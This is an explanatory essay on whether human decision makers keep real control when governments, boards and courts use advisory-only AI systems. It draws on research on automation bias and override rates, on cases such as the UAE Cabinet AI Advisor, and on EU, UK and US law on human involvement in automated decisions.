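# AI advisers without a vote: do human decision makers keep control?

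## What it means for humans to keep the final say

An advisory-only AI system may inform or recommend, but it has no vote, no veto and no power to act on its own recommendation. Some governments, company boards, courts and public agencies use such systems to analyse cases, look up past decisions and forecast costs. The United Arab Emirates, for example, has an AI adviser to its Cabinet. Only people make the decisions, so voters, shareholders or an appeal court still have a person to hold responsible. Whether that person also controls the outcome is a separate question, and economists, psychologists, lawyers and computer scientists have each studied part of it.

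A hypothetical town council must divide €40 million among roads, schools, home care and parks. Before the meeting, an AI system reviews the accounts and flags that home care has overrun its budget three years in a row. It retrieves the minutes from a year when the council cut road repairs and had to reverse the cut after a hard winter. It forecasts each department's costs and drafts a budget, with a paragraph of reasons for every line. Then the members debate and vote. The draft has no legal effect unless a majority adopts it.

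Suppose a council adopts an AI system's draft plan unchanged. The minutes would look the same whether the members had checked the forecasts, argued about the roads and concluded that the draft was right, or had only one evening to read two hundred pages and no figures of their own to compare with the system's.

In *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, the economists Aghion and Tirole (1997) define formal authority as the right to decide and real authority as effective control over decisions. The gap between the two existed long before computers. Shareholders often have little control over their board, and a country's president controls only a small number of the executive branch's decisions. Aghion and Tirole attribute the gap to information, since a superior who knows much less than a subordinate will often do best to approve what the subordinate proposes. Real authority can therefore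 shift without anyone voting to transfer it. *Relational Norms for Human-AI Cooperation*, a 2025 paper on the roles that AI systems take up, describes people deferring to a system because they believe, rightly or wrongly, that it is more competent than they are.

### Advising, acting unless stopped, and deciding

*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (Darapaneni, Padmaja and Gnana Chaithra, 2026) distinguishes four steps: prediction, recommendation, decision and execution. For the council, the forecast that home care will cost €11 million is a prediction, the draft line giving it €11 million is a recommendation, the vote is the decision, and transferring the money is the execution. An advisory-only system stops after the recommendation.

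A council could instead install a system that transfers the money on the first of the month unless a member objects. Members would still hold a veto, but if they were too busy to look, the transfer would go through, whereas under a system that only advises, no money would move. A system that decides alone, such as one that pays out small grants without anyone looking at each case, gives them no occasion to object. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) notes that permission to act directly can change the speed, scope and reversibility of the consequences, and that it removes a chance for review beforehand.

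Liu and Xu (2025), in *Human-controllable AI*, would match AI's role to the risk. AI would decide routine matters such as data entry, make proposals under mandatory human supervision in moderate-risk matters such as content moderation, and only support human decision makers where the stakes are highest. AI would therefore be limited to advising where mistakes would do the most harm, so it matters a good deal whether this arrangement actually keeps humans in control.

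An AI that is formally an adviser can in practice work much like a system that acts unless stopped. This happens if the council's clerk loads the draft into the finance system as the default and the chair asks only whether anyone objects.

Here, a human override is a human decision that departs from the AI's recommendation, and the override rate is the share of recommendations from which humans depart. Only humans can override in an advisory system, though the word is slightly misleading because the AI has made no decision for them to overrule.

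### How people go wrong with advice

Automation bias is the tendency to rely on automated output instead of checking for oneself. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues, 2024) quotes an older definition, in which people use the output "as a heuristic replacement for vigilant information seeking and processing". Skitka's *Automation*, a report for NASA on simulated flight tasks, distinguishes two kinds of error that can result. A commission error is following wrong advice without checking it against other available information, or even when that information contradicts it. The council would make this error if it funded a school extension on a forecast that the enrolment figures in the same folder contradict. An omission error is missing a problem because the system did not flag it, as when a bridge goes unrepaired because the system never mentioned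 it. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), a review of the research, found that automation bias leads to both kinds of error when decision aids are imperfect.

The bridge would not appear in any log of overrides, because there was no recommendation to override. An institution that audits only its responses to advice will therefore miss all its omission errors.

Over-reliance means accepting advice that one should reject, and under-reliance means rejecting advice that one should accept. *Adjust for Trust* (2025) shows how experimenters measure both. They record a person's answer before the advice and look at the cases where it differs from the AI's. Among these cases, over-reliance is the fraction with wrong advice in which the person switches to the AI's answer, and under-reliance is the fraction with right advice in which the person does not switch. Both are failures,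 even though a person who under-relies on advice may seem to keep control. A councillor who rejects every forecast because a machine made it has kept control in one sense, but will write worse budgets.

The terms describe what happened without specifying the cause. Alberdi et al. warn that the word "over-reliance" can suggest a wrong diagnosis and therefore a remedy that does not work. Institutions tend to respond with training or new procedures, which do not address all the causes. A councillor who passes a bad forecast may trust the system too much, or may never have received the invoices.

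Selective adherence is following advice mainly when it matches what the decision maker already believed. Someone who does this can seem to weigh the advice, accepting some and rejecting some, even though it has changed none of their decisions. Fluency is how polished and easy to read advice is, regardless of whether it is correct. The reasons under each line of the council's draft will read just as smoothly when the forecast is wrong.

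### Why an override rate does not measure control

Suppose an adviser gives recommendations in 100 yes-or-no cases and is right in 90 of them. The human rejects the advice in 10 cases, an override rate of 10 per cent. The number of correct final decisions depends entirely on which 10 cases the human overrides.

| What the human does | Errors corrected | Sound advice rejected | Right decisions out of 100 |
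| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Follows all the advice | 0 | 0 | 90 |
| Departs 10 times, always on errors | 10 | 0 | 100 |
| Departs 10 times, half of them on errors | 5 | 5 | 90 |
| Departs 10 times at random (on average) | 1 | 9 | 82 |
| Departs 10 times, never on an error | 0 | 10 | 80 |

Suppose a reviewer departs at random from ten of 100 recommendations, ten of which are wrong. On average, one departure corrects an error and the other nine spoil decisions that were right. That leaves 82 correct decisions (90 + 1 − 9), compared with 90 if there were no reviewer. Yet the logged departure rate is 10 per cent, the same as for a reviewer who caught every error and changed nothing else.

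Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues (2023), in *AI Reliance and Decision Quality*, give the general formulas. The adviser's accuracy is the share of cases in which the human rightly follows plus the share in which the human wrongly departs. The final accuracy is the share in which the human rightly follows plus the share in which the human rightly departs. Subtracting one from the other gives:

final accuracy = adviser's accuracy + right departures − wrong departures

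*An Empirical Evaluation of Predicted Outcomes as Explanations in Human-AI Decision-Making* (2022) gives the example of an adviser that is right two thirds of the time and a human who follows it two thirds of the time. Their joint accuracy can be anywhere from 33.3 to 100 per cent.

What one would like to see is discriminating override, that is, departing from advice more often when it is wrong than when it is right. Even this does not guarantee better decisions. Let the human in the example catch 4 of the 10 errors and reject 6 of the 90 sound recommendations. That is a departure rate of 40 per cent on wrong advice against about 7 per cent on right advice, which is clear evidence of judgment, and the result is 88 right decisions, two fewer than the adviser alone would have managed. To come out ahead, more than half of the departures must land on errors, and the better the adviser, the rarer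 the errors are. (All this holds for yes-or-no questions. A council that correctly rejects a wrong figure for home care still has to find the right one.)

A rate of zero is also ambiguous, because a human who agrees with the AI has not necessarily deferred to it. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) defines reliance only over cases in which the human's own recommendation differs from the AI's, since it is impossible to tell who followed whom when the two match. To distinguish agreement from deference, a researcher needs to know what the human would have decided unaided, so *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) treats uninfluenced human decisions as the necessary baseline. That baseline is often missing outside the laboratory. Schoeffer and colleagues point out that many real decisions involve no independent human judgment before the AI's advice arrives, and that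 people asked for one may anchor on their first guess.

Override rates are still worth collecting. *Just AI Governance and the Forbidden-Boundary Principle* (2026) recommends checking them alongside the reasons for rejection, reviewers' training and the time they spend, and also reading individual cases closely, because a high correction rate does not necessarily mean good oversight.

### Three tests of control

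If the rate is inadequate, three tests could replace it. Together they cover most of what people seem to mean when they say that humans remain in control, and a decision maker can pass one and fail another.

The freedom test is whether the human could have decided otherwise. Sterz and colleagues argue that effective oversight requires causal power, meaning the person can make a real difference to the system or its effects. They exclude "pseudo-options", such as a stop button that does not work or a situation in which nobody takes account of what the person does. They also require self-control, meaning the person can settle on a course of action and follow it through. A legal right to refuse is only part of this freedom. According to *Designing Human-AI Collaborative Science* (2026), approval has substance only when the person can inspect the relevant evidence and objections, ask for further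 checks, and actually override the recommendation or pass it upward. The council fails the test if it may reject the draft but has no staff left who could work out the costs of another before the deadline. In *Keeping an Eye on AI*, Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) call the result an illusion of human control, in which people carry the responsibility without the agency to prevent harm.

The tracking test measures whether departures from the advice coincide with the adviser's errors. When they do, the decision maker is exercising discriminating override. This is close to what researchers call appropriate reliance, which *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) describes as the ability to tell correct advice from incorrect and to act on the difference. Good results alone do not show discriminating override, because someone who merely complies with an accurate system will also score well.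 Freedom to refuse does not show it either, because a person may not know when to refuse; Sterz and colleagues list knowledge of the situation as a separate condition. The test can be applied only when someone can find out which advice was correct. A radiologist's miss may come to light within weeks, but nobody may ever know whether €11 million was the right sum for home care.

The agenda test is whether the human still sets the question and the options. The council's draft divides €40 million among four departments but has no line for raising the local tax, borrowing for the bridge or closing a road. Members could vote freely and catch every error in the forecasts, and still choose only among the options in the draft. Park (2026), in *Behavioural feasible set*, argues that a system which proposes the options and frames the trade-offs can acquire real authority even if managers keep the formal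 sign-off.

Part of that menu may come from outside the institution. Park distinguishes the vendor that trains a model, the organisation that configures it and the user who questions it, and notes that neither the organisation nor the user can undo the vendor's training. He compared versions of one of Meta's Llama models before and after alignment, the training that fits a model to values such as safety and honesty. He found the aligned version much less able to change its recommendation when the context gave it good reason to. He tested the models on written scenarios, which show how far the recommendations can move but not whether managers would have followed them.

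A council keeps the final say if its members can add an option or restate the question, and sometimes do. It would be unreasonable to expect them to invent every option themselves, since human officials have always drafted the council's papers.

Different kinds of evidence bear on different tests. Institutional documents establish who can vote and who can propose items, but not what happens in meetings. Legal texts set a standard for freedom by defining meaningful human involvement, under which a person must be able to change the outcome and must actually consider it. Formal models can show when a sensible decision maker would give up real authority, but not how often this happens.

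Laboratory experiments are the best way to measure tracking, because the experimenter knows the right answers and can plant errors in the advice. They are weak on agenda because they usually fix the question and the options in advance. Studies of repeated use can test whether tracking lasts as using the advice becomes a habit. Court and agency records cover decisions with real stakes and provide plenty of override rates, but they seldom include the right answers or the decision the official would have made unaided. Trials of safeguards test whether changing the procedure improves tracking. One type of safeguard, cognitive forcing, makes people think before they see or accept advice, for example by having each councillor write down a figure for home care before opening the draft.

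## AI advisers in cabinets and boardrooms

The United Arab Emirates has twice announced an AI adviser to its Cabinet. In June 2025 the prime minister, Sheikh Mohammed bin Rashid Al Maktoum, said that a National Artificial Intelligence System would become an "advisory member" of the Cabinet from January 2026. According to Dubai Media Office's *Mohammed bin Rashid announces government reshuffle*, the system would support decision-making, analyse the Cabinet's decisions in real time and give technical advice. The announcement contains no rules on voting, so the word "advisory" is the only sign that the system would not have a vote.

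Under the plan, the same system would join the Cabinet, the Ministerial Development Council and the boards of all federal entities and government companies. This could weaken the checks between those bodies. Suppose the board of a state rail company approves a new line and the Cabinet then reviews it. A Cabinet with its own figures might notice that the board had overestimated passenger numbers, but if it takes its forecast from the same system as the board, it may repeat the mistake.

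The second announcement came on 2 September 2026, when the UAE Cabinet launched the Cabinet AI Advisor. Dubai Media Office's *Mohammed bin Rashid chairs UAE Cabinet meeting, outlines three priorities for government* describes 32 specialised AI advisors that analyse the policies, laws and programmes brought before ministers. They assess the financial, economic, social and environmental impact of each subject, compare it with practice abroad and national priorities, and make recommendations based on approved sources. The National, an Abu Dhabi newspaper, adds that the system will link new topics to relevant past Cabinet decisions and present final recommendations on each subject.

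The September text does not mention the National Artificial Intelligence System. The Advisor may be the promised member under a new name, or a separate system. It does serve one of the same bodies, the Ministerial Development Council, which has since been renamed the Ministerial Council for Artificial Intelligence and Development, according to Dubai Media Office's *Mohammed bin Rashid renames Ministerial Development Council*.

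The published descriptions also leave out how 32 assessments become one recommendation. The finance adviser could favour a desalination plant that the environment adviser opposes. Deciding how much each assessment counts is a political judgment. Ministers can make that judgment themselves only if they see both assessments, because a combined recommendation already contains the judgment of whoever designed the system.

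An official who removes a source from the approved list can also change the advice on every later subject without attending a Cabinet meeting. Real authority could therefore move from ministers to the office that configures the system, without the AI gaining any.

### The system to issue decisions

On the day of the launch, the Cabinet also approved what the official English text calls "a system to issue Cabinet decisions, within a governed framework". The Cabinet AI Advisor and agentic AI, which can carry out multi-step tasks with some independence, would support this system. The stated aims are continuity of work and swift decisions. The text does not indicate who issues a decision or whether a minister has to sign it.

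The Arabic version, *محمد بن راشد يترأس اجتماعاً لمجلس الوزراء ويوجه 3 رسائل رئيسية*, from the state news agency WAM, differs slightly. In it, the Cabinet approves a system for issuing "its" decisions, which suggests that the Cabinet keeps formal authority. The Arabic word for system, *nizam*, can also mean a set of regulations, and its plural appears in the same release beside "legislation" and "strategies" in a list of what the Advisor will analyse. The Cabinet may therefore have approved a procedure that uses AI rather than software that issues decisions.

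At least three arrangements would fit the wording:

- The AI drafts the text of a decision and ministers approve it, perhaps by circulating it between meetings. This would still be advisory.
- The AI circulates a draft that takes effect unless a minister objects by a deadline. A minister who was travelling would in effect vote yes.
- The AI issues some routine decisions by itself under rules that the Cabinet has set in advance. For those decisions it would no longer be an adviser.

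It is therefore unknown whether the system is advisory. Sheikh Mohammed said at the launch that the government does not stop and that "its decisions are continuous". This is weak evidence that some decisions will not wait for a meeting, because he could equally have meant that ministers will approve papers more often.

The official vocabulary does not settle the matter either, because the translation affects whether readers picture an AI that helps or one that acts. The Arabic phrase that WAM translates as "agentic AI" literally means "assisting AI", and the English text's 32 "advisors" are called "assistants" in Arabic. The same ambiguity may explain why The National's *UAE unveils FedAI platform to build 'fastest, most efficient government'* (2026) reports a strategy for "assistive AI", adopted in November along with a national platform for developing and running such tools.

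In April 2026, Sheikh Mohammed went further, writing that AI "analyses, decides, executes and improves in real time". He was announcing a plan to use AI agents in half of government services, so the statement is not evidence about the Cabinet's procedure, but it does show that the government has no general policy of limiting AI to advice.

The Cabinet AI Advisor will also monitor decisions and how they are implemented. This requires no power to act, but it means the Advisor may recommend a programme, forecast its benefits and later supply the figures used to check its own forecast. Ministers who wanted to know how often the Advisor was wrong would need some of those figures from another source.

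### Observers, voting members and ministers

Some company boards have also appointed AI systems. In 2024 IHC, a large Abu Dhabi holding company, appointed a system called Aiden Insight to its board as an observer. In that role, it follows the discussion and can contribute analysis but cannot vote.

In 2025, Samruk-Kazyna, Kazakhstan's sovereign wealth fund, announced that its AI system, SKAI, would have a vote on the board. The legal force of that vote is doubtful because Kazakhstan's law on joint-stock companies has reserved board seats for natural persons. Unless the fund has an exemption, a resolution that passed only because of SKAI's vote could be challenged. The fund could avoid this problem by recording SKAI's vote without counting it, which would make SKAI an adviser.

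Giving an AI adviser a vote that counts may add little to its influence. On a hypothetical board of eight people and one AI system that decides by simple majority, the AI's vote changes the result only when the people split four to four. If each person voted by tossing a coin, that would happen in 70 of 256 possible outcomes, or about 27 per cent of the time. Real board members agree far more often than they would by chance, so the true figure is probably much lower.

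All eight people receive the AI's briefing before they vote. Suppose five of them favour an acquisition and three oppose it. If the AI also voted against it, the acquisition would still pass by five votes to four. But if its briefing persuaded two of the five supporters to oppose the acquisition, the count would be three to five, and the acquisition would fail whether or not the AI could vote. Removing the vote from a system like SKAI would therefore matter legally, but it might hardly change what the board decides.

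In September 2025, Albania's prime minister, Edi Rama, presented an AI system called Diella as a minister for public procurement and said that it would gradually take over decisions on public tenders. A system that awards contracts is not just an adviser. But the decree on the new government made Rama responsible for setting up and running the virtual minister, so a person still answered for it. If officials continued to choose the winning bids, Diella would be at most an adviser, despite its title.

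Bulgaria has experimented with an AI advisory council, which is more modest than an AI minister. Ukraine has tested AI-generated briefs on government acts, which don't require giving the AI a seat or title. These briefs could easily influence more decisions than an AI minister, because ministers may read one for every act that comes before them.

### Influence without a vote

An adviser can affect a decision before anyone votes by directing attention to certain problems, supplying the precedents and estimating what each option will cost. Human officials do this too, but an AI system can do it across many more papers, often in less time than a cabinet or board member would take to check one.

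**Pattern recognition** affects what ministers pay attention to. Yaser Alshehhi, an AI strategy expert quoted by WAM (2026), gives the example of a transport policy with consequences for the economy, sustainability, infrastructure and society. AI could help ministers see links between these areas that a single ministry would miss. This is useful because a transport ministry has little reason to look for costs that fall on someone else's budget. But ministers will discuss the links the system finds, and they may assume there are no others.

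The effect is larger when the system also sorts the agenda. For example, a cabinet might receive 200 proposals in a month, discuss the 20 that the AI marks, and pass the other 180 as a block. The ministers would have voted on every proposal, but the AI would have determined which 180 went undebated. If one of those contained a serious mistake, passing it would be an omission error, which a log of overrides would not show.

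A summary affects which parts of a document its reader notices. OECD's *Ulysses* (2026) describes a tool that helps legislative consultants summarise bills along with their amendments, attached bills and approved substitutes, work that can take them hours or days. The consultants review the summaries and add to them where necessary before politicians see them. A consultant who still reads the bill has a fair chance of noticing a missing amendment, but the more time the tool saves, the less likely it is that the consultant has read the bill.

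Abu Dhabi's Executive Council, the government of the largest emirate, uses AI summaries during its meetings. The National's *Sheikh Khaled chairs first Abu Dhabi Executive Council meeting* (2026) reports that the council's AI Committee System analysed proposals, wrote executive summaries and provided real-time insights. Every output can be traced to its source documents, so a member can check a surprising sentence against the original. AI summaries of records can omit material as well as misstate it, and traceability helps much less with omissions because the summary contains no sentence for the member to trace.

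At that meeting the council's chairman, Sheikh Khaled bin Mohamed, approved expanding a nursery programme from 3,253 children to 12,000 places by 2029. The newspaper did not report whether the AI system had made a recommendation or what it was. Outsiders therefore cannot tell whether the chairman followed any advice from the system, rejected it or made up his mind before seeing it.

**Memory** affects which precedents decision makers see. The link to past Cabinet decisions could be among the Advisor's most useful features, since ministers change and nobody remembers every decision of the past fifty years. But it is hard to decide which past decisions are relevant. If an airline asks for public money, the system could retrieve an earlier rescue of an airline, or an earlier refusal to rescue a shipping company that had made the same argument. Both are sensible precedents, but they support opposite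 decisions. A minister who sees only the rescue will probably think of refusal as a departure from past practice.

Whether a person or the system starts a search can affect what decision makers consider. Alameda County in California offers a tool for searching more than 7,000 board agenda documents, including letters, contracts and resolutions. Users ask questions in ordinary language and receive answers with detailed citations, according to the county's *Transforming Access to County Documents*. A supervisor who suspects that the board once refused a similar contract can ask about refusals. If a system attaches precedents to each paper automatically, nobody has to think of a question. This saves time but also removes an occasion to think of a different question. The two designs are easy to combine, and a cabinet that wants to keep control of its agenda has good reason to combine them.

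The UAE Cabinet has approved a Regulatory Intelligence Office that will use AI to connect federal and local laws with court rulings, executive procedures and public services, according to Dubai Media Office. Officials could use these connections to find clauses that repeatedly cause trouble in court. But they could also overlook problems that never reach a court, perhaps because the people affected cannot afford a lawyer.

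An AI adviser's forecasts affect which options look affordable. Say a cabinet has 100 million to spend and is considering a rail link and a set of clinics. The clinics will cost 45 million. If the AI forecasts 55 million for the rail link, ministers can fund both. If it forecasts 60 million, the total is 105 million and they have to choose. That difference of 5 million is well within the usual uncertainty for a rail project. Ministers who saw a range of 50 to 65 million would at least know that they might be able to afford both.

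Egypt plans a Comprehensive National Data System that will pool data from all ministries, governorates and public agencies. iAfrica's *Egypt Approves Draft Decree for National Data System to Track Government Performance* lists six platforms. One will model scenarios for growth, foreign investment, remittances, exports and monthly inflation, and estimate the country's credit rating using the rating agencies' own criteria. Others will compare spending with results and track Cabinet decisions on a shared dashboard. Sada El-Balad's *قرار حكومي جديد.. مدبولي يطلق منظومة وطنية موحدة لبيانات مصر بالذكاء الاصطناعي* reports that Prime Minister Mostafa Madbouly has since issued the decree for the system. The plan did not include a launch date.

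A forecast that a spending plan would lower the credit rating could end the plan before it reaches a vote, and the forecast would be very hard to prove wrong. If a cabinet approves a project because the forecast cost was too low, ministers eventually learn of the error from the bills, but if it drops a project because the forecast cost was too high, nobody finds out what the project would have cost. Over the years, ministers will see many forecasts that proved too optimistic and almost none that proved too pessimistic, even if the system makes both mistakes equally often. They will therefore learn more about when to override its optimistic forecasts than its pessimistic ones.

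Egypt's plan gives people a defined role in supervising the data. A permanent committee under the head of the Cabinet's information centre will meet at least monthly, set rules for data quality and access, and report to the prime minister every three months. The published outline does not assign anyone to check the forecasts against what later happened.

### Asking a chatbot informally

A leader can also get advice from AI without any of these arrangements, by typing a question into a commercial chatbot. In November 2026, a dispute in South Korea over the president and Google's chatbot Gemini brought this kind of use to public attention.

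One advantage of informal use over an official adviser is that the leader chooses when to ask and how to put the question, and can ask for opposing arguments or end the chat. Nobody has already drafted a decision for the leader to sign. A curious leader with a chatbot might therefore do better on the agenda test (whether the human still sets the question and the options) than a minister who is given a finished recommendation.

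Colleagues are worse off, however. When the Cabinet AI Advisor presents a recommendation, every minister can know that it came from an AI system and ask what it was based on. When a president repeats something from a private chat, the cabinet hears only the president's view. The ministers cannot allow for the chatbot's errors because they do not know it was involved, and an official who would happily correct a machine may hesitate to correct the head of government. Selective adherence is also easy, because a leader who asks a chatbot for reasons to support a plan will get them.

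An official AI adviser can have fixed sources, a record of its advice and rules for confidential papers. A leader's private chat with an AI usually has none of these unless the leader arranges them. An official adviser would therefore make it easier for a government to find out how AI had influenced a decision, provided the government kept the records and let someone examine them.

### The case for the advisers, and the missing figures

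Supporters of the Cabinet AI Advisor argue that ministers will make better decisions with it and remain in charge. Sheikh Mohammed wants a more efficient government with "faster and more accurate decisions". The Emirati experts WAM interviewed expect quicker analysis, a wider range of evidence and recommendations that keep up with changing regulations. Mohammed Alketbi, who works on agentic AI, thinks it could narrow the gap between what governments decide and what they achieve by breaking objectives into tasks and detecting when further action is needed. He stressed that this would not replace ministers' judgment or accountability.

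AI advice can increase a minister's control over decisions. No minister can read every law that bears on a proposal, and without an AI summary, they would often have only a hurried human summary or none. A minister who learns from the system that a transport plan will raise housing costs is better able to decide on the plan than one who never hears about that effect.

The experts, speaking as participants in a national programme, were telling the state news agency what a nine-day-old system should do. One of them, Sultan AlRaeesi, said that AI's growing role in policymaking needs clear governance frameworks covering transparency, validation and accountability. That condition is sensible, but it is hard for people outside the government to judge whether the UAE has met it.

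The UAE has not published the Cabinet AI Advisor's override rate, error rate or recommendation logs, or an independent evaluation of it. Nor is this information available for Aiden Insight, SKAI or Diella. The claim about speed would be fairly easy to test by comparing how long proposals took before and after the launch. Accuracy would be harder to test because someone would have to record what each recommendation predicted, what ministers decided and what happened afterwards, which in some cases would take years.

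Cabinets have a respectable reason to keep the logs closed, since they need to discuss matters in confidence. The UAE lists the confidentiality of Cabinet business among the Advisor's core principles. But an auditor with clearance could read the logs and publish only totals, such as how many recommendations ministers changed and how many forecasts were off by more than 10%. The auditor would also need to sample subjects on which the Advisor raised no concern, to check for omissions.

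Incentives are another reason to want such figures. In April, discussing the move to AI agents in government services, Sheikh Mohammed said the government would measure performance by "speed of adoption, quality of implementation and mastery of AI". An official judged by that standard has a more obvious reason to use the AI than to reject its recommendations. If the same standard applied to the people who prepare Cabinet papers, they could still disagree with the Advisor, but disagreeing could look like slow adoption.

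## What the law requires of the human who decides

An official who signs an AI system's recommendation without reading it has formally made a decision. Lawmakers and judges have had to settle whether this should count as a human decision and what the official must do for it to count.

Most of these legal rules protect an individual, such as a loan applicant, a job candidate or a defendant. A council's vote on the road budget is not a decision about a particular person, and neither is most cabinet business, so the rules mostly do not apply to them. The law therefore requires more of a caseworker who uses an AI adviser than of a minister who does.

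### When a score is already the decision

Article 22 of the GDPR, the EU's data protection regulation, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if the decision has legal effects for them or affects them in a similarly significant way. An organisation may still automate such a decision if this is necessary for a contract with the person, if a law authorises it, or if the person has explicitly consented. When it relies on a contract or on consent, it must at least let the person obtain human intervention, give their point of view and contest the outcome. A law that authorises automation must include its own safeguards.

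Much depends on the word "solely" in Article 22. Suppose software proposes to refuse 500 loan applications and a clerk signs all 500 refusals. On a literal reading, the bank could claim that a human made every decision and that the article did not apply.

The EU's Court of Justice (CJEU) dealt with a related problem in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually known as the SCHUFA case after the German credit agency involved. A lender had refused OQ a loan after receiving negative information about her from SCHUFA. She asked the agency for the data it held on her. SCHUFA disclosed her score and outlined its methods, but it withheld the factors and their weights as trade secrets. It also argued that it only supplied information and that its customers made the decisions.

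The CJEU disagreed, holding that the word "decision" is broad enough to cover calculating the probability that someone will repay a loan. Nobody disputed that SCHUFA's calculation was automated. For the remaining condition, a significant effect on the person, the CJEU relied on the German court's finding that a poor score led banks to refuse consumer loans "in almost all cases". If a lender "draws strongly" on a score, producing the score is itself an automated decision. Article 22 then prohibits it, whether or not the person concerned complains, unless an exception applies.

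The judges wanted applicants to be able to get an explanation of their score. If only the bank's refusal counted as a decision, the agency would not have to give one, and the bank could not, because it generally did not know how the agency had calculated the score.

In Aghion and Tirole's terms, the CJEU gave more weight to the agency's real authority than to the bank's formal authority. The legal status of a score therefore depends on what its recipients do with it. Suppose one bank refuses 98 of every 100 applicants with a low score, while another reads their files and lends to 40 of every 100 such applicants. The same score would probably be a decision at the first bank and advice at the second. According to a commentary in Verfassungsblog (2023), it was less clear that a score counts as a decision than that the other conditions were met, and the CJEU settled this by relying on the referring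 court's description of how lenders behave.

That description is close to an override rate, so it does not show whether the clerks deferred to the score or agreed with it. A lender that claims its clerks agreed would need records of how they reached their own conclusions.

### Designing for oversight under the AI Act

Article 14 of the EU AI Act of 2024 requires companies that build high-risk AI systems to design them so that people can effectively oversee them in use. The Act's list of high-risk uses includes credit scoring, recruitment, assessing eligibility for public benefits, and helping judges research and apply the law. A system that drafts a cabinet's budget does not obviously fit any category on the list.

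Article 14 requires the people overseeing a system to be able to understand its limits, interpret its output, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system. They must also be able to remain aware of "the possible tendency of automatically relying or over-relying on the output". The Act calls this tendency automation bias and treats it as a particular concern in systems that provide recommendations for human decisions. The drafters evidently did not think that leaving the decision to a person was enough to prevent over-reliance.

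Article 14 places a fairly weak duty on builders. They have to enable users to stay aware of automation bias, which a company might try to do with a paragraph in the manual. The article does not require anyone to measure whether users catch the system's mistakes. Under Article 26, organisations that use high-risk systems must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. Unless "support" includes time, an official with four minutes per case could have all of these.

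The Act is stricter about systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other physical features. Two people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, although EU or national law can waive this requirement for police and border work where it would be disproportionate.

None of these duties applies yet. The high-risk rules were due to take effect in August 2026, but an amending law postponed them to 2 December 2027, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as medical devices. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (National Law Review, 2026) reports that the amendment took effect on 27 July.

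### Meaningful human involvement in the UK

UK law deals with the 500 signatures more directly. The UK GDPR, which still carries the EU title *Regulation (EU) 2016/679 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2016), now treats a decision as solely automated if "there is no meaningful human involvement in the taking of the decision". Parliament made this change in the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025. According to Erskine-Fox's *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world*, it has applied since 5 February 2026 and is not retroactive. The corresponding rules for law enforcement, *Automated individual decision-making* (2018), use the same test.

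The same Act made it easier to automate decisions. Inside Privacy's *UK ICO Consults on Draft Automated Decision-Making Guidance* quotes the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator, which describes the change as one from "a prohibition with exceptions to a right of challenge with safeguards". Organisations may now make many significant decisions without a human if they tell people about the decisions and let them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the result. Tighter limits remain for decisions that use sensitive data, such as health records.

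The Act does not define "meaningful", but anyone judging whether human involvement is meaningful must consider how far the decision rests on profiling, which means using personal data to evaluate or predict things about someone. Ministers can also specify by regulation, with Parliament's approval, what counts as meaningful involvement, so a future government could declare that a quick check is enough.

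For now, the most detailed account is a draft, ICO's *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026). The reviewer should:

- assess the decision before it takes effect, while it can still change
- be able to influence the outcome, with the discretion and authority to alter it
- have the training to understand the system's logic, limitations and risks
- take into account the data and other factors behind the decision.

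These conditions apply to every decision. Spot checks are not enough, because unchecked decisions have no human involvement. The ICO consulted on the draft guidance until 29 May 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Information Commissioner's Office closes consultation on guidance on automated decision-making including profiling*, and plans to use it in a statutory code of practice on AI.

In *Meaningful human involvement*, part of a report on recruitment, the ICO compared this standard with what employers do. Most employers thought their tools only supported decisions, because hiring managers looked at the scores and chose the candidates. The evidence the ICO saw indicated that these employers were in practice making solely automated decisions.

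In one case study, a tool rates candidates red, amber or green and gives the manager a copy of each candidate's answers. She has been trained to review every score, but she concentrates on the greens, may look at some of the ambers, and only glances at the reds before rejecting them. The ICO counts the red rejections as solely automated, even though she clicks the button each time. The same tool can therefore be an adviser for one candidate and the decision maker for another, even when the same manager is using it.

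Her overall override rate wouldn't show this, because she might often disagree with green ratings. It would be more useful to know how often she promotes candidates rated red, and whether she reads their answers before deciding not to promote them.

The draft guidance covers most of the freedom test (whether the human could have decided otherwise) but covers tracking less well. A trained reviewer who reads the data is more likely to notice errors, but an employer could satisfy every condition without checking whether its reviewers notice any. The guidance does not count designing a system as involvement, because design happens long before a decision about any particular person. That is reasonable for judging whether someone considered a particular candidate, but the person who chose what raises a candidate's score may have influenced more outcomes than any reviewer.

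### Risk scores in sentencing

American courts have had to distinguish advice from decisions in criminal cases. In *State v. Loomis* (2016), Eric Loomis challenged his sentence because the judge had seen his scores from COMPAS, a commercial tool that estimates how likely a defendant is to be arrested again within two years. The Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed judges to consider such scores as long as they used their own discretion and did not let a score determine the sentence. It also required the scores to come with a list of known concerns about COMPAS.

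The court upheld Loomis's sentence, accepting that the trial judge "would have imposed the same sentence regardless". Green (2022), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, finds this reasoning contradictory. A score can improve sentencing only by changing some sentences, so there is no reason to use one if it may inform only sentences the judge would have reached anyway.

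On a more charitable reading of the ruling, "determine" might mean only that the score must not be the sole reason for a sentence, so a judge could let it tip a close case if he also had other good reasons. That rule is coherent but very hard to enforce. The evidence that the score had made no difference was the judge's own account, and Green cites research suggesting that people often change how they decide in response to an algorithm without noticing, so even an honest judge could be wrong about what he would have done without the score.

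### Rules for officials

Administrative rules tend to focus on who is responsible for the decision. *Accountability*, a chapter of Australian government guidance, advises agencies to ensure that the agency or the relevant decision-maker remains responsible when AI analyses data or recommends an outcome. It also advises them to consider whether the decision-maker can override the AI, what information that person needs about it, and, where the decision calls for judgment, what records to keep of their reasoning. The records are partly meant to let people contest the decision.

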